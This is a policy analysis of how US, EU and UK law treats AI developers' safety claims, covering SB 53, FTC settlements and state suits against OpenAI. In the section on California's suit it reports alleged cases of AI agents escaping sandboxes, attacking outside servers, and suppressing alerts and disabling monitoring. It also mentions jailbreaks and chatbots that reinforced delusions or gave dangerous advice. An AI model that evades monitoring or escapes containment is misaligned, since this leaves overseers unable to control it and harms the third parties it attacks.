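The act would cover a false claim about safeguards against bioweapons, but not false claims about suicidal users, sexualised photographs or voting deadlines. Much of the argument over Fable 5 might not be covered either, because it concerned people using the model to find software flaws, and the act's cyberattack category applies only when the model acts largely on its own.

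The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). Anthropic's draft severity scale also discounts help that weaker models could give, so a developer could rate a jailbreak harmless on its own scale and still have to count the risk under California law.

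The ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and both conditions must be met. An engineer's sincere belief that a filter works wouldn't protect the company if nobody had tested it. But a developer that tested carefully and was surprised by a new attack would probably be exempt, which seems right given how often new attacks surprise careful developers.

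Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller ones are subject to the ban but not to the act's fine. For any company that can be fined, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The act leaves other legal duties and remedies in place, so the same statement could also lead to a consumer protection suit.

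*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI incident. The act's duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. But the act's ban on false statements applies even without an incident. A developer that lied about how it contained models that could cause a catastrophe would break the law even if the models never escaped.

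### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York General Business Law's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains almost the same ban as SB 53 and the same good-faith exception. Under New York General Business Law's *Violations* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

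The governor signed an earlier version on December 19, 2025, and the amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, often described as a softening, did weaken the act in some ways. It removed a penalty of up to $10 million and redefined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. But it also broadened the ban on false statements, which had covered only *knowing* falsehoods in documents that the act required, according to the National Law Review's summary. The new ban has neither limit, so it can cover a launch post or a television interview, and careless statements as well as dishonest ones.

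Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may go further, since its attorney general and a state senator have introduced another bill. It would include "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

How well a ban on false statements works depends on the state's chances of discovering the truth. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. Two less prominent provisions make the checking easier. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report violations, and it requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full version for five years. *Why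 SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that a federal law should go further and let agencies set and enforce formal standards.

### When required disclosures contradict marketing

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside testers. They can do this in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

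These documents give opponents something to compare with the marketing. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) illustrates the danger with a suit by investors in General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, and the full account came out only after California suspended its permit. The court compared the regulatory record with Cruise's public statements and found the gap enough to support the investors' allegations that the statements were false and made knowingly or recklessly.

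The same court dismissed the claims over describing the cars as "fully driverless", which it thought investors would take to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. It allowed the claims over "Level 4 autonomy" to proceed because an engineering standard defines Level 4. This was one trial court's ruling on whether the suit could continue, not a finding of fraud, but the distinction between the two terms could matter a great deal for AI. Developers still choose their own thresholds for a "universal jailbreak". If the industry adopts a common severity scale, a court may hold a company that announces "no critical jailbreaks" to that scale.

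Contradictions can be less obvious than Cruise's. Pao and colleagues describe a company whose report covers incident procedures for one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that the procedures cover every system built on those models. They advise companies to check public statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully".

A candid system card can also protect a developer, depending on who is suing. If investors could already read about a jailbreak in the card, the company can argue that the share price reflected it and the launch post deceived nobody. That argument is much weaker against the FTC, which doesn't expect consumers to read the fine print. OpenAI's disclosure of the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would therefore help it more in a shareholder suit than in a consumer case.

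### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans practices that mislead the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. A statement's overall presentation can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct", and omitting important information can also mislead. If a claim is likely to affect children in particular, courts consider how an average child would understand it. The directive allows exaggeration that nobody takes literally.

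EU countries must let courts or authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is inadequate. The American substantiation rule is similar, except that publishing a claim without already having the evidence is itself a violation. EU consumers harmed by an unfair practice can seek compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract, under conditions that each country sets.

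The EU's AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about safety, but it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. A developer that exaggerates in a launch post mainly risks action under consumer law, but repeating the exaggeration to the Commission could cost it far more than California's $1 million.

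The new Product Liability Directive may have the largest effect on wording. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was at fault, only that the product was defective and caused the damage, which can include medically recognised psychological harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how it was presented when deciding what level of safety that is. An assurance can therefore raise the standard the product has to meet.

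Suppose a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice about dieting. If the developer sold it as a research tool for adults, a court might decide that the public wasn't entitled to expect it to be suitable for children, but the developer couldn't use that defence if it had sold the chatbot as "safe for children". It doesn't matter whether the parents read the advertisement, because the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect. A warning in small print can't make a defective product safe, and the terms of use can't exclude liability.

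In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned misleading statements and omissions to consumers since April 2025, replacing older rules that resembled the EU's. The main change is that the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court.

### Four sentences under the US tests

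"Our safest model yet" is the hardest of these four sentences to challenge. A court might well call it puffery because "safest" has no agreed measure. The developer's best defense is that reasonable buyers know companies praise their new products. But the sentence compares the new model with older ones, and the developer has probably run the same safety tests on the new model and its predecessor. If the sentence appears above a link to those tests, readers may reasonably take it as a summary of the results. It would then need a reasonable basis, and a developer whose new model did worse on self-harm tests, for example, would have trouble explaining why it omitted that result. Fraud would be difficult to prove unless someone at the company had written that the older model was safer.

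"Blocks 95% of attacks" is a factual claim, so the developer can't defend it as puffery, and it is the assurance most likely to count as an express warranty. The developer needs test results to support it before publishing. If the filter stopped 19 out of 20 test attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 75% to nearly 100%, which is poor support for such a precise number. With 1,900 out of 2,000, the interval is about 94% to 96%. Even then, customers will probably assume that "attacks" includes those invented after launch, and the developer would need adaptive testing to support that.

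The claim "No universal jailbreak found in 1,000 hours" specifies how much testing supports it, so the developer must have records of at least 1,000 hours of testing. Even if it has those records and the claim is literally true, the FTC could still find the claim deceptive because of what it implies. If the developer already knew that another team had found a universal jailbreak in six hours, leaving that out would be very hard to defend. It is less clear whether leaving out a method that worked on 31 of 50 tasks would be deceptive. If someone finds a jailbreak a month later, the developer would be wise to add a date to the claim or take it down.

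"Safe for children" carries the most legal risk. The FTC presumes that safety claims matter to buyers, and parents are unlikely to dismiss this one as salesmanship. A reasonable parent would expect the developer to have tested the product with children in mind and found serious harm to be very rare, though they may not expect perfection. Results from adult testers wouldn't support that. If a child is hurt, the parents may be able to show that they relied on these exact words when they let the child use the product, and reliance is the part of a misrepresentation claim that most plaintiffs find hardest.

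### Whether safety claims should count as puffery

Under these rules, "Blocks 95% of attacks" is much easier to sue over than "our safest model yet" because it gives an opponent a number to disprove, even though it is also much more useful to a buyer. Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers, call "plain, nontechnical language" safer in public statements because a court is less likely to measure it against a technical definition.

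Vague wording doesn't always help a developer. A developer that calls its product "safe for children" gives no number, but it promises something buyers care about and will act on. Precise claims aren't dangerous when the developer has good evidence, but that evidence costs money to obtain, and a vague claim can be made without it.

One response would be to stop treating safety claims as puffery. The FTC's 1983 statement already contains much of the argument for this. The law excuses puffery because consumers don't take it seriously, but the FTC presumes that safety claims affect their choices. The FTC is also more cautious about suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because sellers who lie about such products lose customers. AI safeguards are nearly the opposite, because a customer can use a chatbot every day for a year without learning anything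 about how it would respond to a skilled attacker.

A 2024 amendment to EU consumer rules bans generic environmental claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the seller can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. Lawmakers could treat "safe" and "secure" the same way, but they would first need a recognised standard of excellent AI safety, which does not currently exist.

Allowing lawsuits over every general remark about safety would create two problems. Shareholders could sue over "we take safety seriously" whenever bad news lowered the share price, and courts would have to decide what taking safety seriously means. A narrower rule would avoid most of this by requiring evidence for claims about how safe a product is, including comparisons such as "safest yet", but not for statements of values.

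The other objection is that developers would say less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated this objection to the state's ban on false statements. One thought the penalty was worthwhile as long as companies also had to say something sufficiently detailed about catastrophic risk. That condition seems right, and SB 53 largely meets it for catastrophic risks by requiring large developers to publish their assessments. But for most other safety claims, US developers can still avoid liability by saying nothing specific.

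## What regulators and courts have done

Regulators have won orders against several companies that made unsupported claims about AI products. No US court appears to have decided yet whether a leading AI developer misled the public about the safety of its models. Most concluded cases involve small companies that promised something an outsider could test. Suits over broader assurances began in 2026, and nearly all are against OpenAI.

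### Concluded cases about testable claims

The FTC brought the first four cases in the table, Texas brought the fifth, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, brought the last three. All eight ended in 2024 or 2025.

| Company and product | Claim | What the regulator alleged | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, legal chatbot | "World's first robot lawyer" | Never tested whether the output was as good as a human lawyer's | $193,000 |
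| Evolv, AI weapons scanner | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops | None |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | No racial or gender bias, trained on millions of faces | No adequate evidence on bias, and images of only about 100,000 people | None |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | None |
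| Pieces Technologies, summaries of patient records | Fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 | The rate was probably inaccurate | None |
| Delphia, investment adviser | Used clients' data in its AI | Had not done so | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, investment adviser | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | Could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| Presto, voice AI for drive-throughs | Removed the need for staff to take orders | Most orders still needed human help | None |

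Workado's case is the simplest. At the advertised accuracy of 98%, a teacher who checked 100 essays with its tool would expect two wrong answers. At 53%, the teacher would expect 47, hardly better than tossing a coin. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained only on academic writing, so the advertised figure may have been more accurate for that kind of text. A developer that tests its filters on old jailbreaks and then advertises the result for all attacks makes much the same mistake.

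A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Pieces told hospitals that fewer than one in 100,000 of its summaries contained a severe one. By the rule of three, the company would have needed about 300,000 independently checked summaries with no severe hallucinations to support that rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its figure was accurate. It paid nothing, but agreed that for five years it would either disclose how it defines and calculates such figures or have an independent auditor check them. This is probably the most useful remedy in the table, because one way to comply is to publish the definition behind the number.

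Evolv's claims were the closest to an AI developer's assurance about safeguards. It said its scanners would stop dangerous objects and let harmless ones through. In October 2022 a student got a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a school and stabbed another student. The FTC alleged that the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. AI developers face the same trade-off when they tighten a classifier. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts, and it can no longer make such claims without evidence.

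The regulators' evidence was not tested at trial in any of these eight cases. The FTC votes to issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, a much lower standard than proof. Companies usually settle without admitting the allegations, often because fighting would cost more than complying. A settlement therefore doesn't prove that a claim was false or bind a court in the next case, but it does restrict the company that signs it. Each violation of a final FTC order can cost more than $50,000, so the orders against Workado and IntelliVision may matter more than the absence of a fine suggests.

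#### The reversal on Rytr

Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving users the means to deceive shoppers, and that December it barred Rytr from selling any review-writing service. The FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside a year later, saying that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

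Since this reversal, the FTC seems less willing to hold a developer responsible for its users' lies, but there is much less evidence that it will tolerate unsupported claims by the developer itself. The Rytr case was about what customers might do with the tool, not about Rytr's own advertising, and the same FTC leadership made the Workado order final in August 2025.

#### Claims to investors

The SEC's three cases involved what lawyers call "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much a company uses AI or how well the AI works. None of them concerned safety, but they show that the SEC will act over a false description of a product even when the amounts are small. It imposed no penalty on Presto, partly because of the company's poor finances.

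### Tesla's names for its software

California's case against Tesla is different because Tesla contested it. In 2022, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused the carmaker of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both products steer and brake, but a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

Tesla had told drivers this in its documentation. The DMV argued that the warnings didn't fix the problem because they contradicted the names. An administrative law judge heard five days of evidence in July 2025 and agreed that the marketing was deceptive. The DMV adopted the decision in December. It could have suspended Tesla's California sales licence for 30 days, but first gave the company time to change its wording. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV announced in February 2026 that it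 would not suspend the licence. Tesla then sued to overturn the decision.

Tesla paid no fine, but the case shows more clearly than any of the settlements that a short, confident phrase can be unlawful even when the fine print is accurate. The decision came more than three years after the accusation. However, California has specific rules on how carmakers may describe driver-assistance features, and no comparable rule covers the word "safe" in a chatbot advertisement.

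### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

States moved quickly against chatbot companies in 2026. Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI said it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

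The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Two of them depend directly on what OpenAI told the public. The deceptive practices count is against OpenAI and Altman, and the fraudulent misrepresentation count is against OpenAI alone.

Florida challenges several kinds of statement by OpenAI. The most specific, from a LinkedIn post, is "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida also objects to OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", to the implication that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety, and to advertisements that show ChatGPT running a farm or managing someone's health without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

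#### The evidence Florida offers

Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't verify anyone's age. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. If these allegations are right, they count heavily against the words "by default", because a teenager whose age OpenAI doesn't know may not get the protections meant for teenagers. But OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was introducing software to estimate users' ages, which Florida doesn't discuss in its complaint. Much of this part of the case could depend on how well that software worked by June.

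Florida alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation instead of the months it needed, so that it could launch a day before a competing Google model. The state also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this would be strong evidence against a claim that OpenAI tested GPT-4o carefully, but it has little bearing on the models OpenAI was selling when Florida sued.

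The complaint also describes suicides and killings that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. Several of these allegations come from undecided lawsuits by the victims' families. Florida says it has personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". Much of the rest comes from press reports, other people's complaints, and studies that often cover chatbots in general.

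#### Fraud and deception

Florida alleges in its fraud count that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes carelessness, and fraud requires at least recklessness, so OpenAI will probably argue that the wording isn't enough. In the same count, Florida alleges that consumers relied on OpenAI's statements but doesn't name a parent or teenager who did.

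The deceptive-practices count is easier to prove, because Florida's test for deception is much like the FTC's. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Under the statute, a violation is willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive, so the wording that weakens the fraud count is enough for this count.

OpenAI's best argument on this count may be that some of the challenged statements are too vague to mislead anyone. That might work for "core to our mission", which describes a value, but it is less likely to work for the line about teenagers. Although "helps" weakens the promise, parents could reasonably take the line to mean that protections are already on.

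Florida asked the court on September 28 for a temporary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI before a trial. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation. The Florida Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) that the state is also conducting a criminal investigation, which it opened after prosecutors read ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

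### Eight more states

Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own state court. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust and then reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it does these things.

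In response to the complaint about its safety assurances, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. The point about perfection is hard to dispute, but the claim to lead the industry is another comparative assurance with no measure to support it.

The states have reason to think this kind of suit can succeed. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they filed after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on its social networks. The settlement shows that a large technology company may pay a great deal to end consumer protection claims involving children, though it isn't a precedent on chatbots. Because each state has its own statute, separate suits in eight courts may produce conflicting rulings on the same statement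 by OpenAI.

### California's suit over the test environment

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The suit mainly concerns what OpenAI told the public about models it was still testing, rather than ChatGPT's answers. The state is suing under the unfair competition law, which lets it challenge statements that were likely to deceive the public, and under public nuisance law, which lets it ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the community, even if no one said anything false.

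#### The assurances

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled people with three related assurances:

- it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight
- it monitored its models robustly
- its research sandboxes were secure enough to stop a model from getting out and causing damage

The state alleges that OpenAI was breaking its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its defences were too weak. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Part of this is supported by OpenAI's own timeline, which records that staff saw forbidden internet access in May.

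The attorney general describes these assurances in the introduction to the complaint without quoting them, but their exact wording will matter a great deal. "We monitor our models" could be true of a company that monitored most of its internal use but not the tests that went wrong. California would then have to persuade a court that people reasonably took the sentence to cover those tests. "All our tests run under constant monitoring" would be much easier to prove false.

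California also has to connect the statements to the people who read them. A ChatGPT subscriber may not care how OpenAI isolates its research computers, and the company whose servers the agents broke into didn't choose to take part in the test. A public nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because, if OpenAI's testing endangered strangers, what it told them beforehand makes little difference.

#### More than 80 losses of control

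The attorney general's figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing comes from what OpenAI told the office, so it is better evidence than an outside estimate. But it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were and how many test runs there were. A loss of control could be an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website or one that took over a server, and 80 incidents in a thousand runs would be much worse than 80 in ten million.

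California blames OpenAI for much of this uncertainty. It says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state does describe some other alleged attacks on databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases that held health information.

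The attorney general also cites later disclosures, including OpenAI's report in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This makes the alleged danger look less like a single accident, but it doesn't by itself show that an assurance OpenAI gave before July was misleading at the time.

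#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The company also said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The argument that every careful developer has had similar incidents may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, because a judge might be slower to find that it behaved unreasonably. It is a weak answer to the deception claim, because a company that knows the whole industry has trouble containing its models has more reason to be careful about claiming that its own are contained. OpenAI's later repairs are relevant to whether a court order is needed now, but not to whether its earlier statements were true.

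California is seeking an injunction, repayment of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Boone adds that the attorney general wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million customers who each saw a misleading statement.

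### What courts have said in private suits

Dozens of private suits against OpenAI are pending, most of them over harm to users. Very few rulings so far deal with a developer's assurances, and the most relevant ones do so only peripherally.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist had quickly realised that it was. These warnings helped because they matched how OpenAI presented ChatGPT in that exchange, while Tesla's didn't help because they contradicted its product's name. A warning is probably most useful when it doesn't contradict a more prominent claim by the developer.

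In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, including a claim under the state's deceptive-practices law. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The deceptive-practices claim was partly about chatbots presenting themselves as real people or licensed therapists, so it concerned the product's output more than the company's safety statements. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had happened.

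An older case against Uber involved wording closer to that of launch posts. Taxi companies sued Uber for false advertising over phrases such as "safest rides on the road". In 2015, a federal judge in California rejected Uber's argument that this was puffery, because a reasonable customer could take the phrase to mean that Uber's rides were measurably safer than taxi rides. In 2016, Uber agreed to pay at least $10 million to settle a separate suit by the district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles over its claims about background checks and other issues.

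The Uber ruling makes "our safest model yet" look somewhat riskier than the general rules on puffery suggest. But Uber was comparing itself with competitors that used a different, identifiable method of checking drivers, while most AI developers compare a new model only with their own old ones. "Industry-leading safeguards" is closer to Uber's claim because it compares a developer with its competitors.

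The largest award in this area came in August 2025, when a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in which the driver was using Autopilot. The jury based the award on a defective design and a failure to warn, not on a misleading statement. Jurors had heard a good deal about how Tesla promoted the system, but their verdict doesn't show how much weight they gave that evidence.

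### SB 53's first test

In February 2026, the watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law had taken effect less than six weeks earlier. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's published framework required special protections against misalignment at that level and that the company hadn't put them in place.

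OpenAI answered that the framework required those protections only when a model had high cyber capability and could also act on its own for long periods, which it said this model could not do. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. If a framework can reasonably be read both ways, the attorney general would have trouble proving that a statement of compliance was materially false. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments slightly vague, although the act is meant to do roughly the opposite.

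No accusation, including this one, appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The two laws listed on the cover of the November suit don't include SB 53. California may have preferred the unfair competition law because it is backed by decades of case law and the state can use it against ordinary marketing as well as statements about catastrophic risk.

### The FTC's proposed policy statement

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how section 5 applies to AI and when the section overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The FTC reasoned that AI companies tell people, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal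 may therefore deceive its users. The FTC's main example was a state law against discrimination by algorithms.

Twenty-one attorneys general, including the one for the District of Columbia, objected on July 31 in a letter led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026). They agreed that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models, but disputed the idea that a model has a neutral output for a developer to suppress. Developers choose the training data, weigh accuracy against brevity and other aims, and deliberately block some answers. The attorneys general gave the example of requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which safeguards are meant to refuse even if the answer would be accurate.

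The FTC could probably reply that users expect a chatbot to refuse that request, so the refusal deceives nobody. That argument is stronger for requests about nerve agents than for ordinary security work that classifiers block. A developer that publishes a list of what its classifiers block, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, would be in a stronger position under the proposal.

In the proposal, the FTC also took the view that hallucinations don't "in and of themselves" raise issues under section 5, because they come from the limits of the technology and not from a decision to pursue some other goal. The attorneys general warned that developers might eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, which would make any that remained a design choice. The FTC's wording still seems to leave room for a case like the one Texas brought against Pieces, because it is unlawful to give a false figure for how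 often a model makes mistakes, even if the model itself may be lawful.

The FTC and the attorneys general disagreed most sharply over who gets to enforce the rules. The FTC suggested that section 5 may override some state AI laws, though it conceded that the FTC Act doesn't expressly do so. The attorneys general answered that only Congress or the courts can override state law, not an agency's policy statement. If the FTC's view prevailed, it would threaten state laws that require developers to change their models' outputs. General consumer protection laws, which Florida and California are using against OpenAI, look much safer because they prohibit deception, as section 5 does.

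The statement was still a proposal at the end of July, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted it since. In it, the FTC infers a promise of the "best output possible" from companies' general statements about their products. If the FTC adopts the statement, the same reasoning could let it infer a promise of reasonable safety from "our strongest safeguards to date", though it may not intend that effect.

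### Who has paid so far

Small companies received nearly all the orders, but five of the eight companies in the table paid nothing, and the other three paid $593,000 in total. The large sums came from Tesla, Uber and Meta, in cases about cars, taxi rides and social networks.

Someone could check most of the claims in these cases against a fact, such as a knife that got through a scanner. Only Workado and Pieces got into trouble over a percentage or a rate, while DoNotPay and Evolv made promises without one. There is no equally simple fact to check "our most robust safety stack to date" against unless the developer also publishes a test.

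Regulators and courts have barely tested leading AI developers' broad assurances. In September 2025, however, the FTC ordered OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and others to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, as part of a study that did not accuse them of wrongdoing. The state suits against OpenAI do allege wrongdoing, but the oldest was filed only six months ago. Tesla's case took more than three years, so the lack of a ruling on ChatGPT is no evidence that OpenAI's statements are lawful.

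The cases are also a poor sample of misleading claims, since the small vendors may have been the easiest to catch. Agencies with few lawyers prefer cases they can win quickly, and a company with a dozen employees is more likely to settle than one worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An outsider can check a text detector in an afternoon, but checking a claim about internal monitoring requires subpoenas, which California says OpenAI has resisted.

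The first ruling on a leading developer's safety assurance will probably concern teenagers. Florida and eight other states have sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, parents read the assurances at issue, and the alleged injuries need no technical explanation. A ruling on claims about jailbreaks may take much longer. No regulator appears to have challenged a statement such as "no universal jailbreak found", and the testers, who are best placed to prove such a statement misleading, often work under agreements with the developer.

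## Why developers overclaim and how readers take their words

Regulators have seldom penalized a leading developer for an overstated safety claim, so legal risk explains only part of how developers choose their words. To explain the rest, we can draw on research economists have done since the 1970s into what sellers say about a quality that buyers can't check, though most of it concerns other products.

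### A quality that buyers can't see

Some qualities of a product or service stay hidden even after the buyer has used it, unlike the colour of a shirt or the taste of a meal. A motorist whose car runs well after a mechanic replaces a part still doesn't know whether the part needed replacing. Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these "credence qualities" in 1973 because the buyer has to take the seller's word for them.

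Nearly all of a model's paying customers can't judge how well it resists skilled attackers, even after using it, because they never attack it themselves. They also have less reason to find out, since much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. But they notice at once when a classifier blocks a harmless request. A developer that tightens its safeguards therefore gets immediate complaints, while very few people give it credit.

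George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't judge quality, bad products can drive good ones out of a market. Suppose half the used cars for sale are worth $10,000 and half are "lemons" worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $7,000. Owners of good cars who want at least $8,000 then stop selling, buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $4,000. In the same way, if one developer spends $50 million on safeguards, its rival spends $5 million, and both announce their "strongest safeguards yet", customers who can't tell the difference have no reason to pay the first one more.

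FAR.AI's tests found large differences between companies, and some developers clearly invest a lot in safeguards. This theory, taken literally, wrongly predicts that nobody would spend much on them. Fear of a catastrophe, government testing and the developers' own values probably all contribute to that investment. The theory is better at explaining why the investment doesn't reliably bring in more money from customers.

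*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experimental market in which some AI systems were lemons, meaning low-quality products. Participants made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, either alone or by delegating to one of ten systems. Without any information about quality, they used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned little over ten rounds. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons.

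Even participants who saw both scores delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Systems were easier to judge in this market than in the one for safeguards, because the published scores were true and participants could see how good a system was after using it.

### Why silence doesn't always look bad

Sellers with good news should want to share it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this incentive can force nearly every seller to disclose. Suppose four developers know how long expert testers needed to break their safeguards: 100 hours, 40 hours, 10 hours and 1 hour.

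1. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, about 38 hours.
2. The developer with 100 hours does better by publishing. The average for the other three is now 17 hours.
3. The developer with 40 hours publishes, and the average for the last two falls to 5.5.
4. The developer with 10 hours publishes, and buyers conclude that the silent one has something to hide.

Economists call this unraveling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews the theory and explains that unraveling works if sellers can prove any true claim. It fails when buyers don't know how much evidence a seller has and the seller can't prove that it has none. Both problems apply to AI developers. A developer that publishes no jailbreak time may have a bad result or may never have run the test. One that publishes a good result can't easily prove it isn't holding back a worse one.

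The hours are also hard to compare because testers differ in skill and access. If experts break a developer's safeguards in an hour, the developer can commission weaker testers and truthfully report 100 hours. Once buyers suspect this, a developer whose safeguards lasted 100 hours against experts gains little by saying so.

Another obstacle developers often mention is that publishing details of attacks helps attackers. In theory, this matters less than one might expect. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost of disclosure prevents full unraveling only if it is so high that some sellers would rather have buyers assume the worst about them than disclose. The harm from publishing the text of a jailbreak might be that great, but the harm from publishing how many hours it took almost certainly isn't.

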